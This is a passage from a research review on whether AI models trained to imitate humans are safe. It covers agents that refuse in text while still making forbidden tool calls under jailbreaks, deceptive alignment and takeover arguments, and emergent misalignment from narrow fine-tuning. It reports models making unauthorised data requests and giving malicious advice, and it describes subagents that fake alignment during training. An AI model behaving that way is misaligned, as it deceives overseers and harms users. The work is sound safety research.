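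The shortfall is independent of the episode's length only under three conditions. The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. It must use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise the number of possible policies grows with the length. And the total reward must stay bounded however long the episode is. If each step can add or subtract up to 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, even for a perfectly consistent demonstrator. For a demonstrator who varies, as clerks do, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the reward also accumulates at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length.

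Large language models use the same parameters at every step and train on the right loss. The requirement about the demonstrator's policy is harder to meet. A clerk's decision may depend on a phone call that the record leaves out, and no policy based only on the record can represent that dependence. As Ortega and colleagues note, the resulting bias remains no matter how powerful the model is or how much data it has.

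The bound is also too loose to tell us much about rare harms. Suppose an episode scores 1 if no record is altered and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrator is a perfectly consistent clerk who never alters one. Even if the learner chooses among only 1,000 policies, it needs about 850,000 recorded closings to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A large neural network can represent vastly more policies. The imitator may do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

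Foster and colleagues also tested imitation of trained programs in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode. Length also made little difference in a simplified test of text generation, although those results were less clear.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Post-training teaches assistants to refuse harmful requests, largely through examples and ratings of written replies. Experiments in 2026 found that these refusals often don't carry over to the tool calls an agent uses to act, so its words and actions don't always follow the same rule.

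*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that had tools for looking up and exporting sensitive data. The models were asked to do things that the rules of the setting forbade, such as retrieving patient records. Many of the requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Much of Claude's lead came from the 74% of runs in which it didn't use the tools at all. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time.

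In some runs the model refused in text but made the forbidden call anyway. This happened most with GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged tool use. It refused in text in 266 runs, and 211 of those also contained a forbidden call. A prompt telling the models to check that each action was authorised helped all six models, but 219 such cases remained. Since the researchers scored the text after the last tool call, some of these models may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. That is better than disclosing the data, but if the call had been a payment, the refusal would have come too late.

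A model can reason sensibly and still make a bad tool call. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak in the prompt and concluded that it should not help anyone get around security. It then requested four passwords and keys for live systems, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. An outside program blocked the requests in that run, but nothing would have stopped them in runs without such a program. Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but it had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls.

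*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on the same requests in separate conversations, with and without tools. It counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat. With tools, Command R 7B made an unsafe call for 10% of these requests, Llama 3.1 70B for 23% and Qwen3-14B for 52%. The requests in the tool versions named particular tools, and this difference in wording may account for part of the gap. Both studies used models that are no longer the most capable, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

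To find out why refusals fail to carry over from chat to tool use, Gupta and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is associated with refusing. The signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in plain chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool and seldom by producing a safer call. The weaker signal therefore explains part of the problem, but simply strengthening it makes the agent do less overall.

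Training can sometimes make a model that refuses harmful requests in text also refuse to act on them. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal replies. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to tool calls without disrupting the harmless behaviour that the researchers tested. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but the share of harmless requests for which it called the tool fell to 80.7%. Each result comes from a single training run.

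### What records of actions add

If text is a poor record of action, developers can train on recorded actions instead, such as the clicks and searches of people using a website. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, containing 230,965 actions by 3,526 users who had agreed to share them. At each step after the first, a model received the current page and everything the shopper had done so far, and had to produce the exact next action, whether that was clicking a particular element, entering a particular search or leaving.

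DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models that relied on prompting alone, got 11.86% of the actions right. Qwen2.5-7B got 4.25% right before fine-tuning on the logs and 16.67% afterwards, so a small model trained on records of people shopping beat much larger ones trained mostly on text about it. Exact agreement is a hard test because a page of results offers dozens of reasonable things to click, and a model could do badly on it while still making choices typical of shoppers in general.

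Newer models do better, though on different data. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) used OPeRA, a smaller set of shopping logs with shopper profiles. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted 17.06% of actions correctly when given a shopper's real profile and 25.69% when given one inferred by the researchers' system. The test covered only 15 users and 985 actions, but the inferred profile's advantage suggests that the facts people give about themselves are not the ones that best predict their next action.

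Logs like Amazon's also lack the shoppers' reasons, so Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible reason for each action, guided by recordings of real customers thinking aloud. Adding these reasons to the training data raised Qwen's accuracy to 17.26%. It also raised Qwen's F1 score, which balances missed purchases against false alarms, from 26.92% to 33.86% for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. But the reasons are another language model's guesses about why people clicked, and Lu and colleagues did not intend them to reproduce what the shoppers thought.

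Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026), in *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, tested whether models can supply the reasons people give. Their benchmark, PiSAR, pairs screenshots and user profiles with short explanations, mostly from app-store reviews and partly from OPeRA. A separate embedding model scores how close the model's explanation is in meaning to the recorded one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.482 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.459, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.783. A larger Gemma model, fine-tuned on the same data with nearly the same recipe, scored 0.441. Much of the Qwen model's advantage may come from learning how reviewers write, and the benchmark doesn't test whether any model would take the right action. The researchers' company owns the data and has not released them.

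Recordings of people using computers can therefore fill in much of what writing leaves out: the routine steps, the format of each action and what a normal screen looks like. They would show the office agent thousands of clerks scrolling back through a ledger, but not why a clerk stopped at a particular line or what the person on the phone had just told them. They also contain few examples of what to do after a mistake that clerks don't make, such as entering a fee that was never on the statement. Recordings of another AI agent may include those mistakes and how that agent dealt with them. But the office agent would then be imitating the other agent, which may not share people's record of almost never doing catastrophic things.

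## The argument that a pure imitator is safe, and the objections

Suppose that developers solved the problems of turning text into action, produced a model that behaves much as people do, and stopped there without adding any reward. Cohen and Hutter's case that such a system would very likely not cause human extinction, outlined earlier, rests on three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
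2. Very few humans who had such control would cause or allow human extinction.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so its behaviour will be hard to tell from a human's.

A system that took control and let everyone die would be a conspicuously bad imitation, which the third premise makes unlikely. Cohen and Hutter also put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a deadly result. They argue that such a person needs to justify every step of the story, because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target.

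The conclusion is only about extinction. It would still hold if an office agent embezzled money as often as human clerks do, or if an imitator became a dictator but kept its subjects alive. The argument also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners an extinction risk, and they want regulators to restrict those systems without placing the same burden on imitation learners.

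Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, none of which had been peer-reviewed. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised two of them, the attention director (2008) and the rational subroutine (2023). The others are Paul Christiano's Cartesian demon (2016), David Krueger's simplicity of optimality (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive alignment (2019), and Gwern Branwen's character destiny (2022). Most of the six describe what Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, a process inside the network that has its own goal and takes over the network's output.

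### Human planning and optimal planning

People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well probably contains something that plans. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that training would get this planner slightly wrong. A person might plan only a few weeks ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns to plan without that limit. This could happen because learning methods tend to favour simple explanations, and leaving out the limit can make an explanation simpler.

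For example, a clerk tries to close the accounts by Friday and then goes home. A shorter rule is "Do whatever makes it most certain that the accounts balance." A powerful enough system that followed this rule might take control of the bank, the auditors and everyone else who could reopen the books. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, because small mistakes in the imitation might be harmless and developers could choose a type of model that doesn't plan.

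Cohen and Hutter reply that the two kinds of planning lead to very different behaviour, so simplicity won't decide between them. No human has ever taken over the world to make sure of reaching a goal. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that would. Bayes' rule shows how quickly evidence can outweigh simplicity. For recorded actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$,

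$$\frac{P(\text{unlimited} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{unlimited})}{P(\text{human})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(a_i \mid \text{unlimited})}{P(a_i \mid \text{human})}.$$

Suppose an unlimited planner is initially a million times more probable than a human one because it is the simpler hypothesis, but each recorded action is ten times less probable if the planner is unlimited. After six actions, the two hypotheses are equally probable. After twenty, human planning is 100 trillion times more probable.

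The model could instead learn that people plan like humans in most situations but optimally in a few, where the recorded actions fit both kinds of planning. Cohen and Hutter consider this a more cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset than human planning throughout.

But a neural network doesn't keep a list of hypotheses and update their odds. It might learn to plan in general early in training and learn the human limits on planning only later, and it would be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change that explains the data better. If they're right, the dangerous period wouldn't last, but it could still occur.

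Their reply seems to work against a planner that would take over the world to complete a bookkeeping task. It works less well against one that looks slightly too far ahead or cares slightly too little about the rules, because such a planner fits the human data almost as well as an accurate imitator does. This planner might do the bookkeeping badly, but it is far from a threat to humanity.

### Deceptive alignment

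Human data can't rule out a system that imitates people perfectly until training ends. Such a system would be deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers want during training so it can later pursue a different goal. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument of Hubinger and colleagues to imitation by comparing two networks with the same loss. One simulates what a person would do and outputs the result. The other contains a subagent with an unrelated goal. The subagent understands that it is a program on a computer, that training will change its parameters if its output differs from human behaviour, and that its outputs after deployment will affect the world. So it imitates people faithfully during training to protect its parameters, and then acts on its goal.

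Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen, and their examples were reinforcement learning agents. Cohen and Hutter object to applying the argument to imitation learners without new examples, but Hubinger believes it applies to all machine learning.

Cohen and Hutter's more substantial objections concern the subagent's beliefs and its ability to protect itself. To plan for deployment, the subagent must believe that the world will continue after its parameters next change, and that some later state of the network will be itself. Neither belief helps it predict what a person will do next, which is all that training rewards. A subagent that treated the current computation as its whole world would predict just as well, so Cohen and Hutter see little reason for one with these beliefs to emerge.

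They also doubt that the subagent could survive training. Part of the network, which they call the subimitator, must predict what a person would do. The subagent only has to approve that answer, and during training it always does. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should eventually put the subagent's parameters to better use. The subagent can't prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve the answer, which gives it almost no control over changes to a vast number of parameters.

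The subagent and the subimitator might share parameters, which would make the subagent harder to remove. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network trained to identify the subjects of images and the artists of audio files. If training continues on images alone, the network gets worse at identifying artists, even though the same parameters serve both tasks. They expect that the ability to decide whether to imitate would fade in the same way, but they admit that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

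Their objection about beliefs is less reassuring for language models than for imitators in general. Pre-training text includes descriptions of how developers train and deploy language models, so a model needs some representation of those facts to predict the text well. That doesn't mean a subagent would form, or that it would apply those facts to itself. Together, the two objections make deceptive alignment seem unlikely under pure imitation, but they don't rule it out.

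Byrnes (2025), who is much more pessimistic about AI in general, gives this argument some support in *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects future systems based on reinforcement learning to scheme by default, but finds it implausible that the niceness of current language models is merely a front. Pre-training on what a person wrote makes a model more likely to write the same thing, and the model needs no motive to imitate. Kindness in human text usually isn't part of a plot, so copied kindness usually isn't either. But a faithful imitator would still occasionally copy a con artist, whose kindness is a front.

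### Whether predicting people requires more intelligence than they have

Yudkowsky made the rational subroutine argument in a January 2023 tweet. He argued that a model that can simulate a person doing mathematics or working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to do those things. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, the subroutine with this ability would find that the best way to reach its goal is to take control of people, and would do so.

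Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires simulating human reasoning, which is often fairly good but a bit lazy, and doesn't use every available resource. They also distinguish between computing a plan and carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to manufacture computers by sending emails and moving money, nothing happens until someone sends the emails and moves the money. To predict the next page of a novel about an embezzler, the office agent's model might work out how to rob the company, but this would only affect which words it predicts.

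In an agent, the surrounding program executes the model's final output. If the model is imitating a clerk who has decided to send an email, the program sends the email. The agent is then carrying out the clerk's plan, and on this argument there is no reason to expect a different plan to replace it.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published that April, Yudkowsky (2023) makes a different argument, which Cohen and Hutter don't address. He argues that predicting what someone wrote can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" can pick the two primes first and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have several hundred digits, the writer can still multiply them easily, but factoring the product is practically impossible for the model. Similarly, a scientist only has to report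 the results of an experiment, while the model has to predict them. People also make mistakes without trying, but the model's loss falls if it can predict which mistake a particular person will make.

The loss therefore rewards improvement well beyond human ability. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models solved this harder task by thinking the way people do.

Training may leave a model well short of perfect prediction. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers just because lists of numbers and their factors exist online. Even the best model in the Psych-201 experiments was far from predicting people perfectly, and a network with limited capacity can often lower its loss more efficiently by learning something else.

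The safety argument depends on the imitator's behaviour, so greater intelligence would not by itself refute it. An actress can be cleverer than her character and still play the character faithfully, mistakes included. But the extra ability matters if the imitation fails, because the model may then make mistakes that no person could. It also matters if developers later add a reward, because optimising for that reward could draw on abilities the model had previously used only for prediction.

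### Attention, demons and stories

In the attention director argument, a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and whatever makes those decisions is a subagent with the goal of predicting accurately. Since most goals are easier to reach with more resources, this subagent might try to take control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter answer that its goal ends once the predictor makes its prediction. The subagent has only ever seen its choices affect the computation, so a model of the world in which they affect nothing else is simpler and explains its experience equally well. A hardware fault could let a computation affect the outside world directly, but engineers build computers to prevent this, and the subagent would have no reason to look for such a fault.

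Christiano's Cartesian demon argument is a stranger objection, in which a predictor that considers many possible explanations of its data might include one where intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data. These beings would match human behaviour until they saw a chance to gain influence over our world, and then broadcast a deliberate mistake. They would pick important and exploitable worlds at random, hoping to hit on the one the predictor is observing. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation is that the data come from a randomly chosen world of that kind, without the beings who choose it. If the explanation with the beings really were simpler, people should also believe it about their own experience. Christiano considers his argument possibly correct rather than likely.

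In Branwen's story of character destiny, a model infers that the text it is continuing is the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It predicts that such an AI would take over and destroy humanity, so it does the same. Cohen and Hutter point out that people on Earth wrote the text, and that this explanation also fits the text better unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the real world. This reply is much less useful against smaller crimes, because novelists can describe a workable fraud and a model can imitate a character who commits one.

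### Power that no one has had

No one has taken over the world, perhaps because nearly everyone's ambitions are limited, or perhaps because many people have unlimited ambitions but lack the means. No one has ever had enough power to test which is true, so an imitator can't learn from human records what a person with that much power would do.

This also weakens the reply to Krueger. The evidence counts heavily against a planner that would have taken over the world by now, but much less against one that would take over if it could, because such a planner may act quite normally when it has no more power than a clerk.

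The closest evidence is the history of autocracy. A commenter in the forum thread *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* argues from this history that things almost always turn out badly when a human-like mind has far more power than anyone else. Autocrats have killed enormous numbers of people, but they have generally wanted subjects to rule. Their record therefore fits the premise that very few people would accept extinction, but it also shows how much harm an imitator could do without causing extinction.

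The argument depends more on this premise once the imitator has greater powers than any person. The premise is plausible, since extinction would kill the ruler's own family and everyone whose admiration the ruler wanted, but it is a judgment about circumstances that no one has observed. "Very few" could also mean thousands of people, since one in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000.

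One could argue that a pure imitator is safe because a copy of an ordinary person would be no more able to take over the world than the original. That is a good reason to feel safe, but it would apply equally to a weak system with terrible motives, and it no longer holds if the imitator becomes powerful.

### Many copies and rare errors

Developers can make an imitator much more powerful than the person it copies, without making it any cleverer, by running many copies of it or running it faster. Wyeth, in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, argues that this is an advantage. If developers had a faithful simulation of a person, they could speed it up as technology improved, which would give them an effectively superhuman researcher they had good reason to trust.

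But we trust a person because of how they behave as one individual, who needs sleep and has to persuade other people to help. A million copies running at a hundred times human speed would do 100 million years' worth of one person's work in a year. They would be more like a very large organisation, and organised groups have done things that no individual could, including fighting world wars. Copies may also share their errors. When a model's probabilities are wrong, they are wrong in every copy given the same input, whereas human clerks make different mistakes.

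Rare errors also matter when a model runs as many copies. Suppose people never commit a certain act, but a model commits it in one episode out of a million. As in the example of the clerk, the error barely affects the model's loss on human data, adding about a millionth of a nat per episode. A tester who watches 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of seeing the act. Over a billion episodes in use, the model commits it about a thousand times.

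Cohen and Hutter are right that such an act would be easy to tell from human behaviour, but it is hard to distinguish a model with a small chance of committing it from a model with none. Their third premise should therefore include a limit on how often an error can occur before it matters. That limit depends on how many times people use the system and how much damage one error can do.

An imitator's errors need not be random. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* that language models don't always generalise the way people do, citing jailbreaks and the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Once millions of people use a model, a situation that triggers an unusual error can come up repeatedly.

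Extinction would probably take more than one departure from human behaviour. If a takeover needed 100 departures, each with an independent chance of one in a thousand, its probability would be $10^{-300}$. The departures would not be independent, since one mistake can lead to another, but it is hard to see how ordinary errors would add up to a successful plan for world domination. This problem therefore weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument less than it weakens a similar argument about harms that require only one act, such as transferring a company's money to a criminal.

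### Learning beyond the human record

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning as people do. For example, a bookkeeper gets used to unfamiliar software over several weeks, and humanity invented bookkeeping with no one to copy. A learner that improves over millions of steps changes its own parameters along the way. A model trained to imitate that learner has fixed parameters once training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only the temporary activations produced by its input text.

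Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into the trained model's input and ask difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because it would have to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors, with only a fixed number of processing steps for each new token. He doesn't think notes would help, because the model would have to read them with the same parameters and the same number of steps. A human student's brain changes while she studies, so she can build on what she understood last week.

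A commenter on the post disagreed about the notes, arguing that the model could write explanations that its first layers can easily use, which would return the results of its deeper processing to the start of the network. It could also write many explanations and look for a better one whenever it failed to understand. The commenter was unsure whether pre-training would teach a model to do this, but thought reinforcement learning could, though inefficiently. If so, language models could learn new fields, but they would need more than imitation to do it. Nobody has run the experiment, and the successes of current models don't settle whether pure imitation is enough, because developers also train them with rewards.

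Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that language models will never get far beyond what humans already know if they continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation. If they do get far beyond it, he thinks developers will have given them another way to find successful actions, which he calls consequentialism. A consequentialist system wants certain results and searches for actions that bring them about. In his view, this produces ruthless behaviour unless developers find a way to prevent it, and no one yet knows how.

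In the discussion of that post, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To match what people have achieved since the Stone Age, the models would need a way to select new ideas. If they kept whatever they rated as correct, errors would accumulate. Byrnes argues that they would have to keep the ideas that worked, and that over the centuries this selection would replace the influence of human text.

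A reader objected that human inventors also choose ideas by their results, yet most are not ruthless, because they have social instincts. If an imitator can copy the behaviour those instincts produce, perhaps it can also copy how people invent without becoming ruthless. Byrnes doubts that it can copy how people learn over weeks and months, at least for subjects absent from its training data. They disagree mainly about whether imitation can capture human learning itself or only its results.

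Developers are unlikely to wait for an answer. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. Even a company that wants the office agent to close accounts faster than any clerk, using software that no clerk has used, has few demonstrations to train it on. It therefore has an obvious commercial incentive to let the agent practise and reward it for success.

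Even a small amount of reward training can matter. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives a partly invented example of a model writing a difficult proof. Its chance of success is $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pre-training and 30% after later training with feedback and rewards. Pre-training accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, so imitation supplies nearly all of the ability, but the other eight bits make success 300 times as likely. If altering a record earned a reward, the same increase would take the office agent from altering records in one of every thousand closings to altering them in nearly a third. Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply to that agent, and Cohen and colleagues show that a KL penalty for departing from the imitator can't be relied on to keep the agent safe.

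## Which of its many authors the model imitates

The bookkeeping example has so far used only clerks as demonstrators. A base model's demonstrators are all the people whose text is in its training data, the characters they invented, and the chatbots whose output they posted. The model's safety therefore depends on which of them it is imitating at a given moment.

### Conditioning on the author

The formula from Kang and colleagues described a base model as a mixture of speakers, whose weights depend on the text so far. Conditioning means updating those weights on the evidence in the text, following Bayes' rule. Suppose the office agent's model gives 99% of the weight to an honest bookkeeper, who alters a record in one of every 1,000 difficult closings. The other 1% goes to a dishonest one, who alters a record in half of them. The model then alters a record about 0.6% of the time. Now suppose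 the input shows that this bookkeeper has already altered one record:

$$P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{altered}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83.$$

The chance of another alteration rises from 0.6% to about 42%. Other kinds of dishonesty become more likely too. If the dishonest bookkeeper lies to the auditor 80% of the time and the honest one 1% of the time, the chance of a lie rises from about 2% to 67%.

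The calculation is the same whether a user put the altered record in the input or the model produced it by sampling an unlikely token at an earlier step. A human clerk stays the same person after making one bad entry, but the model treats its own mistake as evidence about the character it is playing. Ortega and colleagues described this confusion between acting and observing.

Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to infer the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote a text. That year, the pseudonymous writer janus described the base model as a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots' behaviour as role play. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, from the same year, considered how developers could use the idea for safety by choosing inputs whose most likely author is a helpful human and avoiding those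 whose most likely author is a dangerous AI.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic build on these writers in their persona selection model. In this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its input. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example doesn't show.

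### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the response didn't mention. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces worse behaviour in many other settings, is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters.

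Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure responses, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the code alone can't explain why the earlier ones did. On the persona account, slipping a flaw into a customer's program is evidence of a malicious author, while giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is evidence of a helpful one.

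In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside the network. They first showed that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned after training on bad advice, so the loss of safety training cannot fully explain the effect.

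They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. They compared GPT-4o's activity on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 of the 2.1 million features, mainly by how much their activity had risen. By strengthening or suppressing these features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

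This is the most direct evidence for the persona account, because it connects the misbehaviour to a kind of character found in ordinary writing. However, several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or satire, and models trained on obviously wrong advice often gave absurd answers, so some of these models may be closer to a person giving joke advice than to a criminal. The difference matters less for an agent, because the program around it executes its commands whether or not they are jokes.

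Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers, and many of them became misaligned. In their reasoning, some mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on something already present in the model. (Misalignment that starts with a model cheating to get a reward is a separate body of evidence.)

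One critic of the persona account objects that it could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code mean well and don't know any better. If the fine-tuned models had turned out careless but kind, supporters could have said the models were imitating those people.

Which author the model imitates depends partly on how much evidence it has seen, because repeated evidence can outweigh a large initial advantage, as in Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger. If careless programmers outnumber malicious ones 200 to one, but a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write any given flawed response in the training set, then after eight of the set's 6,000 examples, a malicious author is more likely than a careless one.

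By the same arithmetic, the fine-tuned models should be almost certain to play a malicious character, but they behave badly only some of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures in which 90% of the examples were insecure code. Even when they formatted the test questions to resemble the code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 43% of the time. This doesn't refute the account, because a malicious character might behave normally in most conversations. But it suggests that conditioning predicts the direction in which fine-tuning changes a model better than it predicts the size of the change. The critic is also right that predictions would be stronger evidence than explanations made afterwards.

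### Remedies that depend on the context

The result with requested code suggests a way to prevent emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, then removed it before testing the model. In a simple demonstration, every training response was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" still answered in English when tested, but often in capitals.

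They then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code, but their misalignment elsewhere nearly disappeared. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less.

Developers may not know which data need this treatment. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and books, such as a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos", and the model became somewhat misaligned. The "evil assistant" instruction reduced the effect here too, which suggests that the model had associated odd tastes with malice. That association would be hard to guess from reading the data.

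The remedies can also leave the bad character in place for some inputs. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when the prompt described the user as bored by a "fishing trip" instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Conditioning would predict this, since a mention of fish is evidence that the poisoner is writing.

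The models trained on requested insecure code show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, as Betley and colleagues had found. When the question resembled the training requests, mentioning class materials and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The effect was not clear in GPT-4o, where the rate was only 0.3%. Inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 also misbehaved when the system prompt merely contained an instruction to be direct and honest, perhaps because that instruction was similar in form to the one used in training.

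Further training on good examples helps, but tests can overstate its success. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After only 35 small training steps, its misalignment was down to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and it also looked well behaved. But when they told it to format its answers like Python code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. Most of the original problem had gone, but at that rate an agent that handles millions of requests would still give thousands of misaligned answers.

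If the office agent's training data included a few falsified ledgers among thousands of honest ones, the agent might pass every test in ordinary conversation. It might imitate a dishonest bookkeeper only when the input looked like one of the falsified ledgers. Developers would have to test the agent on realistic accounts, including ones that resemble whatever bad examples it learned from, and they may not know what those are.

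### Descriptions of AI in the training data

A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so the AI characters in its pre-training data become relevant. Many of these, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are poor role models. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, in which it mentioned not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", the stock example of a goal that leads an AI to take over the world. The researchers consider it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips.

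In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions affect behaviour by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training data. One model used ordinary web data. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the pre-training data. Two more used the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

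The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 separate to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

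| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including in situations that the documents didn't cover. The evidence about the bad examples is weaker. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to what a model with no preference would score. The increase also didn't carry over to the other questions.

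Some of the effect lasted through post-training. The models all went through the same supervised training and preference optimisation. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model with bad examples throughout its pre-training also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But bad examples added only near the end of pre-training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

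The idea of making a model safer during pre-training predates Tice and colleagues' work. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues labelled passages of training text by how well they matched human preferences. The model learned from both good and bad text, and users could then ask for the good kind. Tice and colleagues' method is simpler in one respect, because it only adds documents to the training data and doesn't change the training method.

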